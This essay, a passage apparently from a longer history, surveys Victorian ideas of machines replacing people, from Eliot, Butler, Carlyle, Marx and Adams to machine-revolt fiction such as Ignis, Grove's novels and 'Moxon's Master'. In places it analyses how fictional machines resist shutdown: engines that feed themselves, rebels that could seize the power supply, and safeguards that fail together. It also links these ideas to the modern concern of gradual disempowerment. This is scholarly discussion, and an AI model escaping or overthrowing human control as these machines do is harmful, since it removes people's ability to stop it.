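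Whether machines that multiply faster than people would replace them depends largely on whether both need the same scarce resources. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country begins with equal numbers of people and machines, and the number of machines grows 1 per cent a year faster. After a thousand years there are about 21,000 machines for every person. If both live on the same limited supplies, and the country can support 20 million of them altogether, fewer than a thousand people are left. But if the machines run on coal and the people eat wheat grown on land the machines do not use, the human population need not have fallen at all, just as insects greatly outnumber people today and have not driven them out.

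People could also intervene, just as farmers decide how many sheep there will be even though sheep reproduce themselves. Theophrastus would presumably answer that by this time people will be too feeble to decide anything. But then his conclusion rests on that earlier decline, and natural selection adds very little to it, because nearly everyone has already wasted away and hardly anyone is left to drive out. If most people have not wasted away, they can resist.

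Eliot also makes machine reproduction harder than it needs to be. In an online discussion of the essay, *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, one reader finds it odd that she imagined single machines reproducing like living things, when machines could run the mines and factories that make more of them. Butler had described machines reproducing collectively seven years earlier, though with people doing part of the work.

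### Capable without being conscious

Butler's professor feared that machines might become conscious, but Theophrastus thinks they would be better off without consciousness, which he calls "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things". He complains that people make a fuss about every small thing they do. He compares consciousness to a hen tied upside down to a galloping horseman's saddle, which screeches all the way and has no influence on where the horse goes.

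He even imagines a parliament of machines that conducts the country's business without feeling anything. One honourable member discharges an electric current at another, "entirely without animosity". This changes the government's spending estimates, and the market in its debt adjusts automatically.

Eliot's scenario draws on automatism, the view that consciousness never affects behaviour, which Huxley had defended in his 1874 lecture. If that view is right, a machine without consciousness could in principle do everything that people do. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it would not favour conscious beings over unconscious machines. Humanity's successors could then be more capable than people and have no experience at all, a possibility that neither Butler nor Marshall had predicted.

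Theophrastus also treats consciousness as a handicap, which is hard to reconcile with calling it idle. A handicap would have to affect behaviour, and if consciousness affects behaviour, it might sometimes help. He could reply that the brain uses energy to produce consciousness, as a locomotive uses steam to blow its whistle, and that an unconscious machine could save that energy. But unconscious machines could replace people even if consciousness were no handicap, provided that ability does not require it.

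He gives little reason to think that capable machines would be unconscious. He says human bodies "happened to be accompanied" by consciousness. Machines that did equally delicate work might be conscious by the same accident, and nobody could tell by watching them.

Eliot knew this dispute at first hand. Lewes included a long section called "Animal Automatism" in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877), where, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes, he asked whether animals are machines and in what sense feeling does anything in the body. He disagreed with Huxley because he thought that a feeling and the nervous process that goes with it are one event seen from two sides, so feeling could not be a by-product with no effect.

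Eliot gave Theophrastus a theory that Lewes had rejected. When Trost demands to know whose premises he is using, Theophrastus says they are flying about in the air like germs and "Nobody really holds them". This was unfair to Huxley, who had publicly defended the main premise.

### A planet with nobody to enjoy it

Theophrastus ends by picturing a planet full of beings as blind and deaf as rock, yet able to do things as intricate as human speech. He describes "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

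Theophrastus conflates the fear that people will disappear with the fear that nobody will be left to value anything. Either could come true without the other, or nearly so. If conscious machines replaced people, humanity would be gone, but the machines might still enjoy music. If unconscious machines ruled but kept people as we keep horses and dogs, as Butler's letter suggested, people could still enjoy it. Even if humanity died out, animals would still feel pleasure and pain, so Theophrastus's silent planet requires the machines to displace them as well.

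Someone who cares only about the survival of the human species should dislike conscious and unconscious successors equally, but someone who thinks speeches and music are worth having because somebody hears them has much more reason to fear unconscious ones. In *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, Monti takes the second view of Eliot's planet. He calls it devoid of meaning because no being is left to understand it, and finds it gloomier than the last man on Earth in Mary Shelley's 1826 novel.

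The loss would not obviously hurt anyone, since nobody would be left to miss anything. The silent world can be worse only compared with one that might have existed, in which somebody was glad to be alive. Theophrastus mentions in its favour that it also contains no pain. Someone who cared only about ending suffering might prefer it, but most people think their lives are worth having despite the pain.

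Ian Duncan's *Human Forms*, a study of the novel and evolution, ends with this essay. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Duncan reads the essay as countering Darwin's rhapsodic vision of the abundance of life on earth. He also connects it, as Small explains, to an older idea, revived by the physicist John Tyndall, that living things are continuous with minerals at the molecular level. Tyndall used this idea to bring life within the scope of physics, while Theophrastus uses it to suggest that the fittest things may turn out not to be alive.

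### Bulwer-Lytton, Butler and the charge of copying

Eliot took her title from *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Its narrator goes down a mine and discovers an underground people who command a powerful form of energy and have automata for servants. He comes to fear that these people will one day reach the surface and destroy humanity. Eliot kept the idea of a superior race but replaced Bulwer-Lytton's conscious descendants of humans with machines.

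Butler's *Erewhon* appeared anonymously the next year, and many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel. Two months later they learned that Butler had written it, and sales fell by 90 per cent, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Some people suspected him of copying *The Coming Race*. Butler himself later accused Eliot of having "cribbed" *Erewhon*.

Butler may have got the idea from his friend Eliza Savage. In a letter of 24 September 1879, printed in Jones's *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon* (1919), she told him that the only readable bit of *Theophrastus Such* was "a most barefaced crib" from *Erewhon*. Savage was not a careful witness. She says in the same letter that neither she nor anyone else at her club could read the book, though they had kept it for four weeks. Most of the letter is joking, and she was writing to a friend whose latest book had just had bad reviews.

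The two works do overlap, but they differ on several important points:

| Idea | *Erewhon* (1872) | Eliot's essay (1879) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines as limbs | The second Erewhonian's theory | Trost's theory |
| Human bodies | Might become "purely rudimentary" | Grow pale and pulpy |
| Machine reproduction | Collective, with human help | A single machine splits or buds |
| Consciousness | Machines may acquire it | Machines do better without it |
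| Remedy | Destroy the more recent machines | None |

The limb theory is poor evidence of copying, since Ernst Kapp had apparently reached a similar theory independently. Eliot could have found much of the rest for herself. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that she read the *Origin* within days of its publication, and that her friends included the Darwins and the philosopher Herbert Spencer, an early supporter of evolution.

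The same history considers it perhaps likely that Eliot alluded to *Erewhon* on purpose, since she borrows stories and phrases throughout her book. The critic Marc Redfield has asked whether she was deliberately plagiarising Butler, whom others had accused of plagiarism, though nobody can prove that she was.

Eliot probably knew Butler's *Erewhon*, which the public had taken for a sequel to the novel that gave her essay its title. The weakening bodies may well come from Butler. But her main idea, that machines could surpass people without being conscious, is not in his book. She also replaced his best answer to the objection that machines cannot breed with machines that reproduce by budding, which would have been a foolish choice if she were simply copying him.

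## The argument that people lose control to the industrial system: Carlyle, Marx and Henry Adams

George Eliot's machines had to find their own materials and reproduce before they could replace people. Thomas Carlyle and Karl Marx thought people were already losing control to the habits and business arrangements that had grown up around ordinary looms and steam engines. Henry Adams, who like them did not suppose that a machine would have a mind, feared that later engines would be too powerful to control.

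### Carlyle on mechanical people

In *Signs of the Times*, an 1829 essay for the *Edinburgh Review*, Carlyle called his period the "Age of Machinery, in every outward and inward sense of that word". The outward machinery included power looms, steamships and a device that hatched chickens by steam. Carlyle was grateful for much of it, because it could leave people better fed, clothed and housed. He noticed that wealth was also collecting in large masses and pushing rich and poor further apart, but he left that problem to the economists.

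Carlyle worried more about mechanical ways of thinking and organizing than about physical machines. People, he wrote, had become "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand". By "mechanism" he meant any arrangement that is supposed to give the right result no matter who operates it. He thought a good teacher studies each pupil and keeps changing his methods, but the new school systems promised to teach everybody in bulk, "with such intellect as comes to hand". He complained that anyone with a truth to tell first had to call a public meeting, appoint committees and eat a public dinner, and that even mathematicians put quantities into the calculus and turned the handle.

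On this account, people lose control by giving up their own judgement. If a school follows its system and the children learn nothing, every teacher can say he did what the system required. Carlyle thought that people who explained everything by the "force of circumstances" had argued away their own power to act.

Carlyle's history is selective. He credits science to solitary people such as Newton and Watt, but Newton spent decades at Cambridge and Watt began his work on steam while repairing instruments for the University of Glasgow. The procedures he criticizes also protect people from bad judgement, including the judgement of bad teachers.

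Carlyle argues that people can break the chains because they are "of our own forging", and that the only solid reform is the one that each person carries out on himself. This could work for a habit of mind, but it would do little for a weaver, who could recover all his moral independence and still lose his living to a power loom.

### Ure's obedient factory

Six years later, Andrew Ure praised the kind of system that Carlyle disliked. Ure defined a factory as "a vast automaton, composed of various mechanical and intellectual organs", all subordinate to a self-regulating moving force. The intellectual organs were the workers. Ure thought the cotton manufacturer Richard Arkwright had found it harder to train people than to design machinery, because workers had to give up their "desultory habits" and keep time with the automaton.

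Ure said openly that machinery gave mill owners control over their workers. Skilled men, he wrote, tended to be "self-willed and intractable". During a strike around Hyde and Stalybridge, several mill owners asked Richard Roberts's firm for a self-acting mule, one that could spin without a skilled spinner. By December 1834 more than sixty mills were using the machine, which the workers called the Iron Man. Ure concluded that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

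He also believed that automatic machinery was better for workers. In the woollen trade, a craftsman called a slubber still prepared the wool for spinning by hand. If he fell behind after a visit to the beer-shop, he might drive his machine too fast for the children who fed it and beat them with a wooden rod when they could not keep up. Replacing him with an automatic machine would remove the risk of drunkenness. Ure also cited a mule-spinner who told a factory commissioner that he had read several books while his spindles ran. The Spectator, reviewing Ure in July 1835, respected his practical knowledge but found his opinions "rather one-sided".

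### How Marx thought direction left the worker

Marx used Ure's automaton in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that were unpublished in his lifetime. He repeats Ure's phrase about mechanical and intellectual organs and says that the workers have become merely the automaton's "conscious linkages". The passage is now famous as the "Fragment on Machines". *Marx against Marx* dates it to February 1858 and traces the title to an Italian translation of 1964.

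Marx thought that people lost control to the industrial system gradually, as the division of labour broke a craft into ever more mechanical operations, until "a mechanism can step into their places". In his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he partly accepts Babbage's definition of a machine as a union of simple tools driven by one moving power.

With the self-acting mule, the worker lost his knowledge of winding to a machine that belonged to his employer. Once the mechanism controlled the winding, the people beside it only joined broken threads and swept up. The person who understood winding was now the engineer who had designed the mechanism, and the mill owner had bought the result.

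In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx argues that the factory separates the "intellectual powers of production" from manual labour. He writes that a craftsman makes use of a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". Because the engine set the pace, employers could also swap workers without stopping the work. Manufacturers did this between 1848 and 1850, moving people in and out in relays to get round the limits on working hours. Marx quotes employers who reminded their workers that anyone could learn the job in six months.

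The facts of factory life were partly in dispute. Ure said that the attendant of a power loom had almost nothing to do. In 1863 an MP told the House of Commons that one person now minded three looms alone, whereas one person with two helpers used to mind two. His information came from workers' delegates, who were arguing the workers' side, but Marx also cites factory inspectors who admitted that faster work was damaging people's health. Where the work had become lighter, Marx thought it was a kind of torture because nothing about it was interesting any more.

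Butler's professor never explained how machines would acquire purposes that conflict with human ones, but Marx's argument does not require them to. The "Fragment on Machines" opens by describing production as a means for capital, "for which value alone is the end in itself". A mill run for profit already serves the aim of the business, which its workers did not choose.

### Why he blamed ownership

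Ure described a factory first as many workers skilfully tending machines and then, in the same paragraph, as an automaton with workers among its organs. Marx thought the first description would fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fitted only its use by capital. Ure was trying to explain why a cotton mill counts as a factory and a brewery does not, so Marx was reading a good deal into his wording, but Marx also had better evidence.

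The English did not use an American stone-breaking machine, for example, because the men who broke stones in England were so badly paid that the machine would have raised costs. For the same reason, women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. But in parts of the woollen industry, owners replaced children with machinery after the law limited children's hours and parents would not accept lower wages for the shorter day. In each case, owners decided whether to use a machine based on their wage bill, and a change in the law could alter their decision.

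Marx therefore argued that the same machine could have opposite effects. Machinery in itself shortens the time a task takes, but an owner who has paid for it wants to run it for as many hours as possible. He mocked economists who treated any complaint about the owners as an attack on machinery by giving their argument to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*. Sikes tells a jury that the knife is to blame for a cut throat and asks whether they would abolish knives.

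The joke suggests that machines are neutral, which Marx did not consistently believe. Elsewhere he describes machinery as the old means of labour reshaped into "a form adequate to capital". In *Capital* he claims that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to provide weapons against strikes. The engineer James Nasmyth testified that he brought in self-acting tools after the strikes of 1851 and cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750. If owners chose designs in order to weaken the workers, workers who took over the factory would also have to change some of the machines.

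Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued in the early 1870s that even if workers owned a cotton mill in common, they would all have to start and stop at the hours the steam engine required. They could vote on those hours, which would be a real gain in control, but each of them would still have to follow the machinery throughout the working day.

### Laws first, then power

Marx's immediate remedy was legislation. He called the Factory Acts, which limited hours and required some safety measures and schooling, society's "first conscious and methodical reaction" to the way industry had developed. The Acts also eased the competitive pressure that Butler's professor later described, because an employer's rivals had to obey them too. Cooksley, a Bristol firm of nail and chain makers, adopted the rules voluntarily and then complained that neighbouring works were enticing its boys to work for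 them after six in the evening. A London box-maker said he would sign any petition for a general law, because he lay awake worrying that others were working later and taking his orders.

The Acts were still a weak form of control. In 1871 Parliament gave the factory inspectors more than 100,000 extra workshops to supervise but at most eight more assistants. One miner told a parliamentary committee that a man over 70 was responsible for inspecting more than 130 collieries in his district. Marx thought owners would make up for each restriction in some other way, and they did speed up the machines after the ten-hour day came in.

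Marx expected a full remedy only when the working class came to power, "as inevitably it must". Workers would then get a technical education and learn several kinds of work, so that they understood the system they were running. In a more hopeful passage from the *Grundrisse*, reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, the human being stands beside production as its "watchman and regulator" and society gains free time. Marx also wrote there about a "general intellect", the knowledge a whole society builds up. According to *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, he was echoing a British campaign for mass education in the 1820s, and he thought such knowledge would weaken capital's hold.

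A watchman controls a machine only if he can stop it. Marx gives a reason to expect educated workers to understand the machinery better than the spinners of 1867 did, but much less reason to think that a government acting in the workers' name would let them decide anything. Carlyle would have replied that a new constitution cannot improve people who have stopped using their own judgement.

### Henry Adams's runaway horse

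Henry Adams wrote his warning on 11 April 1862, fourteen months before *The Press* printed Butler's letter. He was 24 and private secretary to his father, the American minister in London. According to American Heritage's *Henry Adams' Prophecy* (2024), the Confederate ironclad *Merrimac* had just shown that wooden warships were obsolete. Adams told his brother Charles, a Union officer, that within three weeks the British had found their wooden fleet, their new iron ships and their expensive guns useless.

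Adams then turned from the navy to the human race. "Man has mounted science, and is now run away with," he wrote in a letter printed in *A Cycle of Adams Letters* (edited by Worthington Chauncey Ford, 1920). He believed that before many more centuries science would be "the master of man", and that the engines man had invented would be "beyond his strength to control". He thought humanity might even commit suicide "by blowing up the world".

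Today in Science History's *Power Of Invention Quotes*, which credits a later edition of the letters, has "master of men" instead. It also has "I'll be hanged if I see any reason" where Ford prints "I see no reason", so Ford may have tidied up Adams's language.

Adams gives no argument for the prediction, and his tone is playful. In the same paragraph he expects people to cruise in space and perhaps walk off with the world on their backs like a beetle. He also conflates two dangers, an engine that its operators cannot control and a bomb that works exactly as its users intended.

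His naval example supports a narrower claim. The British admirals still commanded all their ships, but they could not control what other countries invented, and rivalry with those countries forced them to rebuild the fleet or lose their power at sea.

Adams returned to the subject late in life, in his autobiography of 1907. The Wilson Quarterly's *In Defense of Henry Adams* (1983) describes the book as predicting social chaos as technological power outgrew people's ability to control it. Hatch recounts in a study of his thought that, in the years between, Adams had come to see economics as a juggernaut that had run away with the financiers "nominally in control" of it. If the owners were not really directing the system either, Marx's remedy of replacing them might not be enough to bring it under control.

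### Should people change the machines or the institutions?

Marx attributes the loss of control to owners and the pressure of profit, and wants to keep the machines but change who directs them, whereas Butler's professor attributes it to the machines themselves and wants to destroy the recent ones. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar concern about institutions to AI.

Marx's side can point out that people lost their livelihoods in the same way when no machine was involved. English landowners had driven labourers off the land to make room for sheep. The sheep replaced the labourers but had no power over them, and destroying the sheep would not have helped the labourers if the landowners had kept the land. The stone-breaking machine is just as hard for Butler to explain, because if machines were coming to rule people, their use should not have depended on English wages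 rising.

Butler's side can answer that new owners would depend on the machines just as much. By Marx's own figures, 150 hours of labour on self-acting mules produced as much yarn as 27,000 hours at the spinning wheel. A workers' government could share out the cloth differently and shorten the working day, but it could not give up the mules without leaving most people short of clothes. It would also have foreign rivals, and would need ironclads for the same reason the British did. If machines kept improving under these pressures, common ownership would not slow their improvement.

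Marx has the better explanation of the 1860s, when a change in the law or in wages could still decide which machines people used and for how long. Butler's worry becomes more serious if machines take over so much of the knowledge that no owner, worker or inspector can tell whether they are running well. An institution can direct machines only if somebody in it understands them, and Marx's plan to educate the workers assumes that people can keep up with the machines.

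Authorities had already tried banning a machine. Marx describes the ribbon-loom, which wove several ribbons at once and set off riots among weavers in the seventeenth century. Hamburg burned it in public, and the emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. The Dutch had also banned it, but began to permit it under certain conditions in 1661. The bans delayed the loom for generations in some places, longer than Butler's 1863 letter would suggest, but did not keep it out permanently.

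Both remedies need institutions, since even the Erewhonians abolished their machines by law. Institutions often work by changing machines. At one Irish mill that used rollers to prepare flax, accidents killed six people and maimed sixty between 1852 and 1856. According to Marx, simple safety devices costing a few shillings would have prevented every accident, but the owner had not fitted them to the machine.

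## Machine revolts in nineteenth-century fiction

Butler and Marx both thought people would lose control of their machines slowly, without a battle. Such a gradual change is hard to turn into a novel, and in the 1880s and 1890s a few English and French writers described machines that rebel instead. These writers had to decide why a machine would turn on people and why nobody could stop it, which the essayists could leave vague. Their model was Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, although its creature is not a machine.

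### The mate that Frankenstein refused to make

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life and immediately abandons him because he is hideous. The creature is friendly at first, and for months he secretly helps a family of cottagers. When he finally introduces himself to the blind father, the son comes in and beats the creature with a stick. The creature could tear the young man apart but holds back, and he doesn't declare "everlasting war against the species" until that night. He then calms down and decides to try again, but the family has fled. Later he pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and her companion shoots him.

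Shelley's creature has ordinary human wants, and people make him an enemy by mistreating him. His resentment is believable because Victor built him from human remains and he educated himself from human books. Later writers gave much the same feelings to locomotives, even though locomotives have no human body or education.

After murdering Victor's young brother, the creature asks for a female companion and promises to take her to the wilds of South America. Victor agrees to make her but destroys her before she is finished. He reasons that she has promised nothing herself, and that if the two had children, "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth" that might endanger the human species. He thinks it would be selfish to put humanity at risk for his own safety. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's best friend and then his bride.

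Victor's decision is an early example of relinquishment, giving up a technology because of where it may lead. He sees that a breeding pair, unlike a single creature, could cause an unlimited number of deaths. But the danger would have grown slowly, giving people centuries to notice it. The economist Thomas Malthus had estimated that a population with plenty of food doubles every 25 years. At that rate, two creatures would need more than 700 years to reach a billion, roughly the human population in 1818. Victor also overlooks the easier precaution of making the female unable to have children, though he is designing her body himself.

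### Grove's locomotive

Reginald Colebrooke Reade, under the name W. Grove, wrote the fullest Victorian story of a machine revolt. According to Victorian Research Web's *Reginald Colebrooke Reade*, he was an architect in Torquay, Devon. He published *A Mexican Mystery* in 1888 and its sequel, *The Wreck of a World*, in 1889.

The SF Encyclopedia entry *Grove, William* summarises both plots. In the first novel, a brilliant Mexican engineer descended from the Aztec emperor Montezuma designs a locomotive that feeds itself. After his death it becomes malign and almost indestructible, and people deep in the mountains worship it. Grove hints that it may be an avenging spirit of the Aztecs. The sequel is set in the twentieth century, after the locomotive has infected all sorts of other engines with consciousness. They rebel against a human race that has become extremely dependent on them, and by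 1950 they have driven people out of the continental United States. The main characters settle in Hawaii and found a utopia.

The self-feeding mechanism matters most because it removes the simplest way of stopping an engine, which is to let it run out of fuel. An express locomotive of the 1880s might burn 40 pounds of coal a mile. With four tons on board, it would stop after about 220 miles unless someone added more, and it would need water well before that. People could defeat even a hostile engine by staying away from it for a day. Butler's professor had worried that steam engines had stomachs of their own, but men still had to fill them, whereas Grove imagines an engine that feeds itself. Its inventor dies before it turns dangerous, so the person who understood it best cannot help.

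One locomotive could still do only limited harm, so Grove makes the trouble spread like a disease between existing machines. This is much faster than the evolution Butler and Marshall described, which needs generations of new machines. It also takes away people's usual protection against breakdowns, which is that machines rarely all fail at once. Suppose a town has ten engines, each with a one in a hundred chance of failing on any given day. All ten will practically never fail together if the failures are unrelated, but the chance could be as high as one in a hundred if one cause can affect them all. In the civil war in *Erewhon*, even the enemies of machinery fought with the latest weapons, but people cannot do this when all the machines have joined the revolt.

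The revolt is a catastrophe because people depend on the machines. Butler's professor had pointed out that a population that has grown with steam power cannot give it up without starving, and Grove's engines can take that power away. The engines also reproduce, so people cannot win simply by wrecking them one at a time.

The least convincing part of Grove's story is the infection, because nothing in an ordinary engine of the period could have received the consciousness that the locomotive passes on. A governor, for example, has two balls and a valve, and contact with another machine would not enable it to form an intention. Consciousness would not make an engine hostile either. Horses are conscious, and most of them have pulled loads for people for thousands of years. If the avenging spirit is real, it supplies the missing motive, but the story is then about a ghost in a locomotive.

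Hawaii is also an imperfect refuge, because steamships have engines too and could reach it, though locomotives could not. Still, Grove gave his revolt a specific date and place. Some of his younger readers could hope to be alive in 1950, whereas the contented citizens in *Erewhon* expected the machines' victory to be at least ten thousand years away.

### The steam workers of *Ignis*

Six years before *The Wreck of a World*, the French count Didier de Chousy anonymously published *Ignis* (1883), a satire in which workers made of metal rise against a city of the idle rich. Lévêque (2024), in *De la consommation à la consomption*, recounts the plot in detail. A British company sinks a shaft 12,000 metres deep in the north of Ireland to tap the heat at the centre of the earth. Its miners go on strike for more rest and for free air to breathe. The chief engineer, Archbold, replaces them with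 Africans bought for 4,000 francs each, and explains that England forbids the slave trade only on the surface. The Africans all die when the last of the rock gives way, and Archbold's colleague Hatchitt remarks that they had already given their maximum output.

In de Chousy's *Ignis*, the company taps the earth's heat and builds a city called Industria, where machines called Atmophytes do all the work. De Chousy describes them as "men of iron and copper", with steam for blood and electricity to move them. Then engineers carelessly improve them until they have souls and can think. At first the machines only make seditious grinding noises and insult citizens, and a few leave the basements to which the constitution confines them and stroll in the street.

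Industria's parliament debates the revolt. One member, Greatboy, wants the citizens to treat the Atmophytes as friends instead of slaves, and Hatchitt wants to crush them. While the members argue, the machines pour out of the workshops, and others join them from the suburbs and the countryside. Communications are cut, and the city's microphones amplify the noise of the rebellion. Hatchitt dies trying to regain control. The crowd has just broken down the door of the town hall when Archbold thinks of turning off the electricity, which stops every machine.

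De Chousy's engineers cause the revolt by giving the machines abilities their work does not require. An Atmophyte that could shovel but not think would have been just as useful to Industria and much safer. The citizens then lose time because they treat the first signs of revolt as a matter of manners and politics, although they have had a complete technical remedy from the start.

Turning off the power works only because the rebels are foolish. Machines more intelligent than people, as these are supposed to be, would have seized the electricity supply before attacking the town hall. Turning off the power also stops all work in the city, because its people no longer do any. Industria could manage for an afternoon, but a month would be much harder, and its citizens would eventually have to switch some of the machines back on.

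The machines never get the chance to try again, because a Dr Penkenton decides that the citizens deserve to die for playing God and blows up part of the globe through the shaft. A merchant named Burton then wakes up and finds that he has dreamed the whole story. A man therefore deliberately causes the worst destruction in the book. SF Encyclopedia's *Didier de Chousy, Comte* also notes the book's satire on venture capitalism, and de Chousy seems less interested in what machines might become than in how the company treats whoever works for it. The strikers, the Africans and the Atmophytes are in the same position, and Hatchitt gives the Atmophytes the answer that employers had long given strikers.

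### A locomotive with a child

In *The Revolt of the Machines* (1896), by the French anarchist Henri Ner, better known as Han Ryner, a series of labour-saving inventions leads to the revolt. Durdonc, the Great Engineer of Europe, wants to abolish human work. Tools came first and spared people's hands, then came machines that needed only fuel, and then Durdonc's predecessor made machines that could find their own fuel. People still have to build the machines, so Durdonc designs a locomotive, the Jeanne, that can give birth without the help of any other machine.

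The Jeanne has a daughter and will not go back to work without her. One night Durdonc steals the little engine, and the Jeanne sets off across Europe to look for her. Every locomotive she meets abandons its carriages and joins the search. After eight days she tells them who took the child, and complains that people limit the engines' food and melt them down when they are old. Millions of locomotives surround Durdonc's palace, and the cannons meant to defend it turn to face it. He admits that he has dissected the child to see how a naturally born machine works. The Jeanne crushes him and screams, "I have killed God!"

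Each of Durdonc's steps saves labour and seems sensible on its own, but together they produce an engine that does not need him. Etzler had wanted machines to multiply for much the same reason, and he had not considered that they might care about the results.

Ryner at least offers a reason why a machine would have feelings. The Jeanne tells Durdonc that because he gave her all the functions of a living being, he also gave her the emotions. But living things do not generally have parental love. Most fish abandon their eggs, and an oak does nothing for its acorns after dropping them. Animals look after their young where doing so has helped enough of the young to survive, over many generations. The Jeanne, as the first of her kind, has no ancestors, so her love for her daughter would have to come from Durdonc, who boasts that he has no emotions.

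Her victory does not last. The other machines fear what might follow, which one of them calls "anarchy", and submit to people again in return for some apparent concessions. Ryner was making fun of revolutionaries who lose their nerve, but he had also noticed a gap in the revolt plot, since machines that want to overthrow their masters may have no idea what to do next.

### One machine and its maker

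Some other stories involve a single machine with no will of its own. In Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855), the architect Bannadonna builds a mechanical figure that moves along a track and strikes a great bell on the hour. Shortly before one o'clock, he is touching up an engraved face on the bell, right where the blow will fall. The figure arrives on time and kills him. Melville writes, "So the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him." Ada Lovelace had warned twelve years earlier that the cards might give an engine wrong orders, and Bannadonna dies because his machine follows such an order. Similarly, in Jerome K. Jerome's "The Dancing Partner" (1893), a toymaker builds a clockwork man to dance with girls who are tired of clumsy partners. At a ball it whirls one of them round faster and faster until she dies, and nobody can stop it.

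Edward Page Mitchell's "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879) appeared in the *New York Sun*, according to The Public Domain Review's *Colonizing the Cosmos*. In the story, a Swiss inventor improves on Babbage's calculating machine and puts the result in the skull of a man with a severe mental disability, who becomes Baron Savitch, a rising figure in Russian politics. An American called Fisher finds out, fears what a mind with perfect logic and no conscience would do with power, and ends the Baron's career. The machine gains power without overthrowing anyone. People give it power because it is good at its job, as Butler expected them to, and they don't know that it is a machine.

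Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899) is the best known of the group, and much of it is an argument. In the Standard Ebooks edition, the inventor Moxon tells the narrator that a machine thinks about the work it is doing. His evidence is a vine that he planted a yard from a stake. The vine grew towards the stake, changed direction each time he moved it, and eventually grew to a tree instead. Butler's professor had used a potato in much the same way, and the vine is no better as evidence. Moxon also claims, without evidence, that matter absorbs some of the intelligence and purpose of the person who shapes it.

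The narrator later finds Moxon playing chess with a squat figure in a red fez. Moxon says "checkmate" and steps back behind his chair. The figure begins to whirr, as if it had "escaped the repressive and regulating action of some controlling part", then shakes, leaps across the table and strangles Moxon to death. Bierce's machine loses the game, whereas Poe had argued that a true chess machine would always win.

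Bierce leaves two explanations open. The machine may be angry, since it shrugged and banged the table earlier in the game, or its regulator may have broken. It cannot be trying to win, because the game is already over. Several scholars in the 1980s and 1990s proposed that there was no thinking machine and that either a jealous mistress or Moxon's assistant Haley killed him. Library of America's *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018) reports that few readers have accepted this, though the narrator admits at the end that he is less certain than he used to be.

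Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)* also calls the story almost certainly the first to suggest that artificial intelligence could become sinister. However, *Ignis* had suggested this sixteen years earlier, and Grove had done so ten years earlier.

### What the revolt plot adds and what it assumes

| Story | What gives the machine its own ends | What makes people vulnerable | How it ends |
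|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Human feelings, then cruelty | Victor abandons the creature and keeps it secret | Victor dies pursuing the creature |
| "The Bell-Tower" (1855) | Nothing; it follows its design | The maker stands in its way | It kills him |
| "The Ablest Man in the World" (1879) | A reasoning mechanism in a human body | People do not know what he is | A man who finds out stops him |
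| *Ignis* (1883) | Improvements that add thought | Nobody else does any work | An engineer cuts the power |
| Grove's two novels (1888–89) | Consciousness that spreads between engines | Dependence on engines that feed themselves | People lose the continental United States |
| "The Dancing Partner" (1893) | Nothing; it is clockwork | Nobody can stop it in time | It kills the girl |
| "The Revolt of the Machines" (1896) | A mother's feelings | Engines and cannons all change sides | The machines win, then submit |
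| "Moxon's Master" (1899) | Thought, or a broken regulator | Moxon works almost alone | It apparently strangles him |

The novelists improved on the essayists by describing specific failures. Butler's professor wrote that the servant gradually turns into the master, a claim too vague for a reader to check. *Ignis* and Grove's novels suggest asking of any machine whether people can still cut off its power. Ryner's cannons raise the question of whether the safeguards against a machine could fail along with it. Both questions applied to real engines, even for readers who found talking locomotives absurd.

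The novelists did not argue that machines would have a motive to revolt. Their fictional machines resent hard work, short rations and insults, as a servant would. People resent such treatment partly because their ancestors had to compete for food and standing, and those who put up with anything tended to leave fewer children, but locomotives have no such history. Natural selection might have led Marshall's self-copying machines to seek coal, but hating their makers would not have helped them get more of it.

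The machines in *Ignis* and in Ryner's story are resentful because they stand for workers. Their resentment serves the satire, but it makes both stories poor evidence about machines. The outcomes of the revolts are also poor evidence, because de Chousy chose to have Industria survive and Grove chose to have the United States fall.

A revolt also makes the danger easy to recognise. When steam men break down the door of the town hall, everybody knows who the enemy is, and Archbold only has to find the switch. The mill owners who bought engines to keep up with their rivals had no such moment, nor did the dwindling people in George Eliot's essay. A reader who had learned about the danger from *Ignis* might have watched for a revolt and paid no attention to machines that remained useful.

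The remedy also depends on the motive. If machines rebel because people treat them badly, Greatboy is right and kindness should prevent it, as it probably would have with Frankenstein's creature. Kindness would not have saved Bannadonna, because the figure that killed him did not act out of resentment. He needed to stand clear of the figure, or to build one that stopped when somebody was in the way.

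## Whether Butler and Eliot meant what they wrote

Nobody reads Han Ryner's story about a locomotive that has a daughter as a prediction. Samuel Butler and George Eliot are harder to judge, because they argued at length that machines would replace or rule people, but did so through invented speakers. Readers have taken Butler's machine writings as a sincere warning, as a joke at Darwin's expense, and as a demonstration that a clever writer can make a false analogy convincing. Butler commented on all three readings, though not always consistently.

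### Butler's explanation to Darwin

*Erewhon* came out at the end of March 1872, and some reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look ridiculous. Butler wrote to Darwin to correct this (Darwin Correspondence Project, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*). He called the theory that machines are about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", then put it into the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible" and how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition.

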